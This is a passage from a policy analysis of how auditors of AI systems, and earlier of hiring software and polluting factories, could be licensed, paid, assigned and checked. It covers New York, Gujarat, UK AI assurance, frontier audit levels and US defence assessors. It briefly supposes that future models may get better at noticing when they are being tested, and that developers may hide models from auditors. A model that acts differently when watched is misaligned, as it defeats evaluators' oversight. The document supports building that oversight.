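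A later and larger collection looks less flattering. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered 116 audits, which 44 reports from 11 known auditors contained. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, since the reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 9-in-386 chance of being low, the chance of finding at least one among 30 would be:

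1 − (1 − 9/386)^30 ≈ 51 per cent

The low ratios are not really independent of one another, and the two samples differ. Even so, an employer could honestly describe much the same record as "98 per cent of results were fine", while a critic could say that half of the audits found a problem.

### Which faults came from the auditors

Some of the auditing was bad. Several audits used invented test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when real data is scarce. Some of these audits generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough invented applicants, such an audit would give almost any software a ratio close to 1, however biased the software was. Gerchick and colleagues also found tables in which the selection rate did not match the number of applicants printed beside it.

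In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), 17 auditors and other experts described how the audits were done. They disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and their own expertise ranged from social statistics to software engineering and occupational psychology. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer's own company, on the theory that this was independent enough. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although New York City prohibits this. One client had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half of the country's population is.

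A competent licensing office could have kept out the worst of these auditors or removed them later, but it would have helped less with the other problems. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to rule-breaking, and most of the rest came from audits that followed the rules.

Missing data is the clearest example. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the rules require the auditor to count these people but leave them out of the ratios. Suppose the software selects 50 per cent of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio would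 rise to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. They recognise that the assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. A good auditor would publish the range, but the law does not require it.

Access was another problem that better auditors could not have solved. The law puts duties on employers, but the software companies often hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that these companies resisted sharing it, and one auditor described getting "aggressive" with them. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

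| Fault | Main cause | Would a test of auditors' competence have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers publish an audit | Narrow definition; employers judge for themselves | No |
| Employers keep bad results private | Small risk of a fine, larger risk of a lawsuit | No |
| Median score used instead of the employer's real cut-off | The city's formula | Only if auditors added a better measure |
| Software companies withhold data | No duty to give access | No |
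| Applicants of unknown sex or race left out | The city's rules | Partly, since a good auditor might publish a range |
| Scores from a random number generator | Poor judgement and loose rules on test data | Yes |
| Tables that contradict themselves | Carelessness | Yes |
| In-house audits and guessed data | Auditors and employers ignoring the rules | Yes, if the office could withdraw a licence |

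In 54 per cent of the audits, some group had an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition makes impossible because it compares every group with the most successful one. This may not be a sign of incompetence, because Gerchick and colleagues found that these ratios generally arose when auditors disagreed about which groups should be eligible for the comparison. For example, an auditor who excludes a very small group from the comparison but still reports its ratio can get a figure above 1. If auditors can read a definition this short in different ways, a licence for frontier evaluators would need very careful drafting before two licence holders could produce comparable reports.

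### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which lists faulty complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. A vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department had received two complaints in two years.

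That is not surprising, since an applicant who never learns that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

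The Comptroller's review weakens the case for a city licence in one respect, because the same department would presumably have issued the licence. Its officials reviewed 32 companies and missed nearly all the problems, so they might also have approved the auditor with the random number generator. Defenders of licensing can reasonably answer that examining 11 auditors is much easier than watching thousands of employers. A small office could have read one past report from each auditor in a few weeks.

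Groves and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to the defenders'. They call for standards, oversight and certified or accredited auditors, along with clearer definitions, better access to data and more enforcement. New York's experience supports this whole package better than it supports the credential alone. It can't show how much a credential would have added, because the city never had licensed auditors working under the same law for comparison.

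### What approval meant in Gujarat

Gujarat provides a better test because researchers could compare two groups. Its audit scheme dates from 1996, when the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory had to choose an audit firm that the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had approved. The board looked at a firm's technical staff and laboratory, and it could withdraw its approval. This approval was a licence, because a report from an unapproved firm did not satisfy the law.

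The approval concerned auditors' ability to take accurate measurements but gave them little incentive to report them. Each factory chose and paid its auditor and could hire another the next year. Factories often paid less than a full set of measurements would have cost, so an auditor could make money by skipping the measurements and inventing the figures.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board over two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 240 of them stayed in the ordinary system and 233 entered the new one, which made four changes:

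- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technicians from engineering colleges returned to the factories and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings, which they picked at random.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

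The ordinary system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. So about 52 of every 100 factories were over the limit but had a clean report from an approved auditor. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

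Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Firms that worked in both systems at once also reported more truthfully in the new one. This result matters most for the licensing debate because each firm had the same approval, staff and laboratory in both systems, and only its incentives and supervision differed.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the ordinary group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment once the board could see accurate figures. The board could close a factory, whereas New York's law attaches no consequence to a bad result, so truthful audits might have achieved less in New York even if every employer had published one.

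### How far each case supports licensing

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that official approval does not keep auditors honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It does not show that approval is useless, because every auditor in the study was approved and nobody knows how unapproved firms would have performed under the new rules. A firm without a laboratory could not have reported accurate readings no matter how much the researchers paid it. The most likely explanation is that approval ensured most auditors could do the work, and the new rules made them willing to do it.

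The study also does not show which change made the difference, because the factories in the new system got random assignment, the common pool and the repeat measurements together. A government that copied only one of them, such as random assignment, might not get the same result. The pollution board did adopt random assignment in 2015.

McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, argues that a government relying on private auditors must itself take on "auditing the auditors". This requires rules on who may audit, how companies select auditors and how auditors do the work. A licence is mainly a rule about who may audit. New York had a weak rule on that and weak rules on almost everything else, so its failure had several causes. Gujarat already licensed its auditors, and their audits became far more truthful when researchers changed how they were selected, paid and supervised.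 If Congress could do only one of these things well for frontier AI, the evidence favours rules on pay, assignment and repeat checks over a credential.

This evidence has limits too. The dishonest auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke, and the technicians who checked their work could get the correct readings. In frontier AI evaluation, even honest evaluators may be wrong because nobody has a reliable method, and neither better pay nor a licence would fix that.

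### Using Gujarat's measures without a licence

A common pool would be the easiest of these measures to copy, and Koivula and Tlaie's plan for AI assessments already includes one. A law could require large developers to contribute. The body running the fund would choose evaluators based on their past work and would not rehire bad ones. Evaluators it turned down could still test models and publish their results, so no one would need a licence. The fee would have to cover a thorough evaluation, because a fixed fee that is too low would give evaluators the same reason to cut corners that Gujarat's auditors had.

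Random assignment can also work with only a few evaluators. With three, a developer that preferred the most lenient evaluator would get it a third of the time instead of every time. More importantly, leniency would no longer bring an evaluator extra business.

But a small market causes problems. An evaluator that specialises in biology can't take a random assignment in hacking, and one whose staff recently left a developer should not assess that developer or perhaps its closest rival. After these exclusions, only one evaluator might be eligible. The same few evaluators would also keep meeting the same five to eight developers, so an evaluator might stay friendly with a company that could offer its staff jobs. A developer that disliked its evaluator could give it slow or partial access, unless the law guaranteed access, as the FRONTIER Act would.

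Repeat checks need to be more frequent when there are fewer reports. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and technicians independently had a one-in-five chance of repeating each. The chance of repeating at least one would be:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 per cent

An evaluator with one client might write only two reports a year. If an official had a one-in-five chance of ordering a repeat of each, the chance of at least one repeat in a year would be:

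1 − 0.8^2 = 36 per cent

To reach 89 per cent, the official would need to repeat about two-thirds of the reports. That is affordable for five developers, but each full repeat gives another team access to a company's most sensitive models. The developer may also have changed the model by the time the repeat is finished.

In a cheaper check, the first evaluator would have to keep the transcripts of its tests, and a second team would mark a random sample without seeing the original marks. The second team would not need access to the model, though it would still have to protect dangerous information in the transcripts. This check would catch invented results and lenient marking but not the choice of easy tests, so occasional full repeats would still be necessary. For those, the developer would have to keep a copy of the model version that the first evaluator tested.

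Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but careful evaluators can get very different results if they count a model's cheating differently. A disagreement between two evaluators would therefore not prove that either was dishonest, and the reviewer would have to check whether the first evaluator had disclosed its choices and applied them consistently.

For the same reason, paying for accuracy is the hardest measure to transfer. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the repeat measurements because the repeats were close to the truth. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other, they would learn to use the same methods, and an evaluator that found a danger the others had missed would lose money. A fund could instead plant flaws in a test model and pay a bonus for finding them, because the fund would know the right answer.

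Security is the strongest remaining reason for some form of official approval. A developer that picks its own evaluator can refuse one with careless staff or weak computer security. Random assignment removes that protection, so someone would have to vet evaluators before they entered the draw. Neither the developer nor the public should have to accept an unvetted stranger having access to a model without safeguards. The fund could make vetting a condition of its contracts, but its staff might lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign spies and thieves, a gap that a government security clearance would fill.

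## Proposals to recognise evaluators in stages

Somebody has to vet frontier evaluators, at least for security, no matter who chooses and pays them. But a government can vet them in stages, and do some of the vetting after they start work. Two proposals would build up a profession of AI auditors first and recognise it formally as its methods improve. One comes from the British government, the other from nearly 50 researchers at universities, nonprofits and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

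### The options Britain weighed

In Britain, this work is usually called AI assurance, which covers any check on whether an AI system is trustworthy, from a bias audit of hiring software to a test of a frontier model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that more than 500 companies and 12,500 people did such work. Officials couldn't tell how good it was. Some practitioners held certificates, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

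The government considered approving the procedures that firms use, the firms themselves, or the people who work for them.

A firm that tests hiring software for bias might get its testing procedure certified, so that customers would know what they were buying. The government wants the assurance market to grow, but it thought it was too early for this. The technical standards were new and few firms used them, and a certificate could suggest that experts agreed on a method when they didn't. A firm that found a better procedure would also have trouble switching to it, which is the critics' argument about freezing methods. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking the security of computer products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the cost.

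Accrediting whole firms was also difficult, because their services vary so much that officials could not easily write requirements to fit them all, and there were few standards to examine them against. UKAS had started with a narrow pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and has since continued that project. Certification shows that a company has a management process, but not that its AI works well.

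The variety of services is less of an obstacle in frontier evaluation than elsewhere, because a handful of evaluators do a few kinds of work for a handful of developers. The shortage of standards is more of an obstacle, because frontier tests go out of date fastest.

The government judged that certifying or registering professionals had the most potential in the near term. It thought that creating a regulator for the profession immediately might also be premature, so it chose preparatory steps. A consortium of professional and standards bodies would write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assurance work requires, and a map of the information that each type of check needs. A certification scheme could follow, perhaps for auditors first, because auditing is one of the more mature parts of the market. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance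 methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

### What Britain has delivered

The government started with funding. In January 2026 it announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) puts the investment at £10.5 million, and NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund. If the £10.5 million came out of the promised £11 million, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else.

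According to *Centre for AI Measurement*, a procurement notice from DSIT, the science and technology department that wrote the roadmap, the centre will research good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems, and help companies validate new testing tools. DSIT put off the other kinds of approval largely because there were no agreed measures, and the centre is the only step that works on that problem directly.

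The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, led by BCS, the professional institute for computing. Its members include UKAS, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives it an initial term of one year. By the end of that year, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, it should have produced the code, the skills framework and the information requirements. It should also have advised on whether to certify professionals or merely register them, which the government has not yet decided. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, still expects auditors to come first, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

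In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) said that work on all three documents was underway and that the sector still had no agreed skills framework or professional body. It also said that the innovation fund was only then opening for applications, months after the promised date. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, compared AI assurance with medicine and law at a conference in Edinburgh that month, but conceded that it was "still an emerging field".

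None of the three documents appears to have come out since. If the consortium keeps to its timetable, Britain will have the materials for a certification scheme in June 2027, 21 months after the roadmap, but still no certified auditors. This is slow, but the delay does less harm than a similar one under the FRONTIER Act would, because British firms can carry on working in the meantime and nobody's legal duty depends on the consortium finishing.

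### Certifying people or certifying firms

Shortly before the roadmap appeared, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Groves had also led the interviews with New York's hiring auditors. Nearly all of the 15 wanted some kind of credential, but they disagreed about almost everything it would involve.

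They agreed that assurance takes technical skill, knowledge of the law and experience in managing risk. But they doubted that any one person would be expert in all three and thought a team should do the work. This is awkward for a scheme that certifies individuals, since a firm could employ several certified people who all know the law but cannot test a model.

Some interviewees saw little point in a certificate for people who were already good at the job. Groves and colleagues point out that if the best practitioners don't apply, a certificate could become a sign that its holder lacks experience. Others worried that the training would go out of date. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so someone who qualified on chatbots might have to relearn most of the job within a few years. The interviewees also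 disagreed about who should award the certificates, and many suggested their own organisation.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, which a professional could add over a career. They also suggest regular recertification, noting that British toxicologists must renew their registration every five years. Five years would be far too long in frontier AI. The study is small and most of its subjects would gain from a larger profession, as Groves and colleagues more or less acknowledge. It is therefore better evidence of where practitioners disagree than of whether credentials work.

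Certifying people also doesn't address the main worries about frontier evaluators, which are that an evaluator depends on one client's money, has weak computer security or chooses lenient tests. These are problems with the organisation, and even a brilliant and honest tester can't fix them. Gujarat's auditors had the technical skill and still reported false figures.

Personal certification has one advantage in such a small market, because officials may hesitate to shut down one of only a few evaluators. Striking off the person who signed a misleading report would leave the evaluator in business and available for the developer to hire. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law already require a named person to vouch for each report, and either could make that person answerable to a professional body without requiring the whole staff to be licensed.

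### What each AI Assurance Level needs

The second proposal covers only frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should state how much confidence readers can place in an audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees for itself rather than takes on trust. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI. The paper states that not all contributors endorse everything in it.

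Suppose a developer says it tests every model for biological dangers before release. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own biological tests on one system and mostly believes what the company says about its procedures. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the release records and asks staff in several departments what happened. An AAL-3 auditor watches each release as it happens and can look at anything else in the company. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may have forged the records and hidden a second model, and tries to detect this.

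| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it could miss | Ready, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; all safeguards removable; test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Faults in anything the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
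| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, the training data, all relevant staff, and decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

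Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose, and the last two dates depend on significant investment starting soon. Elsewhere they say AAL-3 currently looks very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even AAL-1 would give outside evaluators more time than some had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

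AAL-2 gets most of its strength from sampling. Imagine that a developer ran 40 safety tests and misreported four of them. If the auditor picks ten at random and repeats them, the chance that it catches at least one of the four is:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70 per cent

Repeating ten of the 40 tests gives an auditor a good chance of catching a careless or selective developer. That chance falls to zero if the developer chooses the ten. It is also zero if the worst results came from a model the auditor doesn't know exists, even if the auditor repeats all 40 tests.

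Brundage and colleagues worry most about this last kind of mistake, which they call an abstraction error. The auditor correctly assesses what it examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. A developer might have excellent safeguards on its public model and almost none on a more capable one that its researchers use. Or it might guard its public website well but keep the model on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy it. At AAL-1 the auditor knowingly runs several of these risks, so readers can infer little about the company as a whole from its conclusion.

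Conclusions at any level can also become outdated within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A developer that updates its products constantly might then rarely have a valid audit, but its customers should know that.

### Recognition up to a level

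Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. The levels make it possible to recognise evaluators only for work that current methods support. A biology group might qualify for AAL-1 tests of biological ability, and a security firm for AAL-2 checks of who can open a developer's most sensitive files. No evaluator could sell an AAL-3 audit until someone had shown that such an audit was possible.

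Recognition should set only the highest level an evaluator may claim. An AAL describes a particular audit, and even the most skilled evaluator can't reach AAL-2 if the developer gives it only three weeks and an ordinary interface. The published report would therefore need to state the level the audit reached.

The compliance audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act cover roughly the organisational half of AAL-2. One of the paper's examples of an AAL-2 finding is that the developer followed its own rule for approving a release, which is close to what those auditors would have to establish. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessment covers the whole company continually and is nearer AAL-3, so the bill would license work at about the level Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult. If the sponsors adopted the levels, they could license the compliance audit now and let the IVO report at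 whatever level it reached.

The labels could mislead people, though. "Moderate assurance" sounds respectable, and a customer who hears that a company reached level 2 of 4 may not realise that the auditor assumed the company wasn't trying to deceive it. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the model it tested with the one on sale, so it should catch a simple substitution like PIP's, but it could miss a whole project that the developer concealed. Printing what each level cannot detect next to its number, as the paper does, would be safer.

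A government would also need someone to check that evaluators deserve the levels they claim. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. It would probably find it easier to hire technical experts than the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would, and a minister or president would have less direct control over its individual decisions than over the Under Secretary's. Its inspectors could also repeat part of an auditor's work, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

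The proposal is too cautious about payment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but they insist on funding from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they would rely on waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, disclosure of contracts, and a spread of clients for each auditor. The frontier market is too small to provide that spread. A common fund to pay auditors would make sense from the start.

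### Standards later or accreditation now

A report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the field as nascent, with few organisations able to do rigorous work and no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. It proposes letting the science, practice and tools advance "in parallel to longer-term standards", and lists accreditation as an area for continued development.

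Much of this is sensible. Evaluators learn by evaluating, and a standard written before anybody has tried the work would probably be bad. The report also openly describes the weaknesses of each type of assessment. For instance, repeating a developer's tests can expose mistakes in how the developer ran them, but reviewing the test design can't, because the reviewer doesn't run the tests.

But in the meantime, developers would decide nearly everything. They would engage outsiders where they thought it appropriate, at the times and depths they expected to be useful, and give them only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to have enough access to find things the developer did not think to mention. An auditor can't do that if the developer decides what information is necessary. The Forum's report mostly describes what its members do and doesn't claim to prescribe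 standards, so it would be unfair to read it as a plan for regulation. However, if it is used as an argument for waiting, it comes from companies that would face less scrutiny during the delay.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues for starting to create standards and regulators for AI assurance now, before a disaster. Accounting got most of its own after crashes and frauds. The paper calls for rules on independence, standards of practice, accreditation of firms and individuals, and clear rules on who is liable when an approved system does harm. It admits that the science is young and that in many areas nobody yet knows how to measure what matters.

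The main source arguing for accreditation is Shea Brown, whose audit firm, BABL AI, also trains and certifies auditors, which gives Brown a commercial interest in credentials. Brown would build accreditation before anything else because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. This is the market for lemons again, and it fairly describes a hospital or an insurer buying its first AI audit. It fits frontier developers less well, because they employ many of the world's best AI researchers and can judge an evaluator for themselves. In their case it is the public that can't tell which evaluators are competent, so an accreditation scheme should be designed for readers of the reports, not for the companies that commission them.

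Accreditation can't do much by itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was also interviewed by Fathom, says that she always has to work out with the client what a good result would be, because there are no clear standards. That may produce a useful test for a client that wants to improve its product. In a compulsory audit, though, it would let the company help to set its own pass mark, and accrediting the auditor would not change that. Chowdhury suggests standards that state what an evaluation must achieve without naming the tests. These standards would help with this problem and would go out of date less quickly.

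Fathom's list is more persuasive if one separates the parts that need better science from the parts that don't. In 2027, legislators could ban auditors from owning shares in their clients, require them to keep their records, and decide who is liable when they are careless, all without new ways to measure AI. Accrediting auditors to judge whether a model is safe has to wait for better methods, and Fathom offers no way to tell when those methods are good enough.

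### What would end each stage

The other proposals have the same gap. Britain will move to certification once the building blocks are in place, but its roadmap doesn't explain how to tell when the market is mature enough for the options it postponed. Brundage and colleagues give dates, but their date for AAL-2 has passed and there is no agreed way to check whether the forecast was right. The lack of a clear test for moving on is the best objection to working in stages. Frontier models keep changing, so someone who dislikes regulation can truthfully call the science immature every year. Interim arrangements can also last a long time, as the SEC's informal list of rating agencies did for three decades.

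One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed argued in 2025 that making annual audits compulsory in 2027 would give the profession a couple of years to get ready. Illinois has done much the same by setting a deadline of 2028. A deadline creates demand for audits, and the study found that practitioners expected regulation and market demand to do the most to build their profession. Voluntary demand for outside assurance has lagged behind supply. A government that waits for a mature profession before requiring audits may therefore wait a very long time, because few people will train to do audits that nobody is required to buy.

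A fixed date works badly for the credential, however, because when it arrives officials have to approve evaluators who aren't ready or postpone the deadline, as Europe did repeatedly with medical devices. It would be better to set a date for the duty to hire an evaluator and make each stage of formal recognition depend on meeting set conditions. The thresholds below are only illustrations, but they show that such conditions can be measurable.

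Registration does not require such a test. Evaluators could disclose their funding, staff links and methods from the first day, and accept rules on conflicts of interest.

For compliance and security audits, the government could create records for an imaginary AI company, plant 50 breaches of the company's framework in them, and give the same files to every interested firm. It might begin recognising auditors once three firms had each found at least 45 of the breaches with only a few false reports. Requiring three would avoid giving the first successful firm a monopoly. Security and accounting firms already do similar work, so this stage could plausibly begin within a year.

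Testing models is harder, but an auditing game could serve as the exam. Examiners would hide a dangerous ability in about half of 20 models and ask each evaluator to say which ones have it. With a pass mark of 16 right answers, somebody who tossed a coin for each model would pass 0.6 per cent of the time, and an evaluator who was right nine times out of ten would pass 96 per cent of the time. With only five models and a pass mark of four, the coin-tosser would pass 19 per cent of the time, so a small exam would let in too many guessers. If the examiners used open-weight models, which anybody can download, no developer could hold up the exam by refusing access. Those models are some months behind the best ones, so a pass would be weaker evidence that an evaluator can test the newest models.

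Recognition for judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate has no comparable test, and a good safety record would not help much. Suppose that each developer really had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance of seeing none in 300 developer-years would still be:

0.99^300 ≈ 5 per cent

Ruling out a risk that high with fair confidence would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years with five developers.

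A government could instead score evaluators on smaller events that happen more often. Before each release, the evaluator would state the chance that outsiders will get past a given safeguard within 90 days, or that the developer will have to report a serious incident within a year. After two or three years, the government could check whether events that an evaluator called 10 per cent likely had happened about 10 per cent of the time. An evaluator with a poor record should not declare that a company's catastrophic risks are acceptable. A good record would justify more trust, though skill at predicting these events might not carry over to dangers that nobody has seen.

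Recognition should also be reversible. If evaluators who passed in 2027 fail on 2028 models, perhaps because those models are better at noticing when they are being tested, their recognition should not cover the new models until the evaluators pass again. Under a fixed-term licence, they would still appear qualified to evaluate those models.

CAISI or Britain's new measurement centre would be a natural choice to run these tests. Developers should not run them, because they may prefer delay, and neither should the evaluators already recognised, because they may prefer fewer rivals. The law should give the chosen body a deadline for holding each test and publishing the results. If it missed the deadline, evaluators that met the security and independence rules could receive temporary recognition, as the US defence department's cybersecurity assessors did, so that nobody would gain by stalling.

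If the exam were held and every evaluator failed, no evaluator should be recognised at that stage. Developers would still have to hire an evaluator, and every report would state the failure. Legislators would then know that outside testing could not yet detect the dangers they were relying on it to find, and would have to decide whether developers could keep releasing such models anyway.

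## Provisional assessors in US defence cybersecurity

The US defence department has tried staged recognition on a large scale. In its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, private firms check whether military suppliers protect sensitive information. The department let these firms start work before they met the full international standard for inspectors, and set a deadline for doing so. In July 2026 it suspended the phase that would have made most outside assessments compulsory, partly because there were too few assessors.

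### Why the Pentagon wanted outside assessors

A company that makes parts for a fighter jet may hold drawings that aren't classified but would still help a foreign military. The government calls such material controlled unclassified information. Since 2017, contractors that hold it have had to follow a federal standard with 110 security requirements. For eight years the Pentagon largely accepted their own statements that they complied. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* cites a 2022 review in which the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation.

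Congress had asked for a common framework in December 2019. Contractors complained that the first version of CMMC was costly and complicated, so the Pentagon announced a simpler one in November 2021. The final rule took effect in December 2024. Contractors with less sensitive information assess themselves. Many of those with controlled information would need a certificate from an outside firm that they would hire and pay. A certificate generally lasts three years. A government team also assesses contractors on the highest-priority programmes.

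### From provisional assessor to accredited firm

A private nonprofit called the Cyber AB (for "accreditation body") approves the assessment firms. It has worked under a Pentagon contract since November 2020, but it charges the firms fees and receives no money from the government.

In the early years, the Cyber AB kept a roster of provisional assessors. It temporarily authorised these individuals to carry out formal assessments and report back on how to improve the method, so they were testing the assessment process while they used it.

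Firms had to do more. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) lists 12 entry requirements, including insurance, a review of foreign ownership and access to a certified assessor. For the most demanding one, a Pentagon team examines the firm against the same 110 security requirements that the firm will later check in others, and the firm must meet all of them to pass.

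An authorised firm can issue certificates immediately, but it has 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. The programme's rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) also gives the Cyber AB 24 months to meet a related standard for accreditation bodies. The Cyber AB may authorise firms in the meantime, and accredits them once it complies.

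| Status | Who holds it | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional assessor | An individual | Temporary approval from the Cyber AB | Replaced by full certification |
| Authorised assessment firm | A firm | The entry requirements, including the Pentagon's security examination | 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Accredited assessment firm | A firm | The same requirements, plus compliance with ISO/IEC 17020 | The Pentagon repeats its security examination every three years |

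A Cyber AB notice set 2 January 2025 as the date when authorised firms would first appear on its list under the final rule. For firms authorised that day, the 27 months end on 2 April 2027. The inspector general put the Cyber AB's own deadline at December 2026 at the earliest. If the Cyber AB took until then, it would have less than four months to accredit the whole first group.

The Pentagon sensibly lets assessment firms wait to comply with the standard for how an inspection firm runs itself. Staff who take part in an assessment must still undergo a government background investigation, and the firm must prove its own security before it sees anyone else's secrets. A frontier evaluator with access to a model without safeguards could likewise meet strict security rules on its first day and complete its other qualifications later.

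The Pentagon was less careful about how long an authorised firm's work stays valid. A firm in its 27th month of authorisation could certify a contractor and then fail to win accreditation, and the certificate might still be valid for almost three more years.

### Faster entry

According to *DCMA pauses audits for CMMC assessment organizations to address program changes* (Friedman, 2021), the Cyber AB listed five authorised firms in November 2021. The Pentagon had just stopped examining new applicants because it was redesigning the programme. The list grew to 48 firms by September 2023 and 92 by late 2025. If the Pentagon had required full accreditation from the start instead of recognising firms provisionally, there might have been none until the Cyber AB met its own standard, perhaps as late as December 2026.

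Its effect on the quality of their work is much harder to judge. The inspector general examined the files of 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023. All 11 had met ten of the 12 entry requirements, but the Cyber AB had been careless with the other two. It had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two firms, possibly because it lost them when it changed computer systems. At four firms, it had not verified that the quality control lead was certified. The Cyber AB's chief executive said it had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think quality control leads needed technical skills.

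The Cyber AB also had a poor way of checking that these people worked for the firm. If a firm said its lead assessor was on staff, the Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and accepted it if it followed the firm's usual pattern. A former employee might still have a working address, so the check was reliable only if firms closed old accounts promptly, which is one of the 110 things CMMC assessors are supposed to verify.

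These are paperwork failures and don't prove that anyone assessed a contractor badly. The Pentagon's own examination was more rigorous. In December 2022 its team found that one applicant did not meet 23 of the 110 requirements and had never done the required risk assessments.

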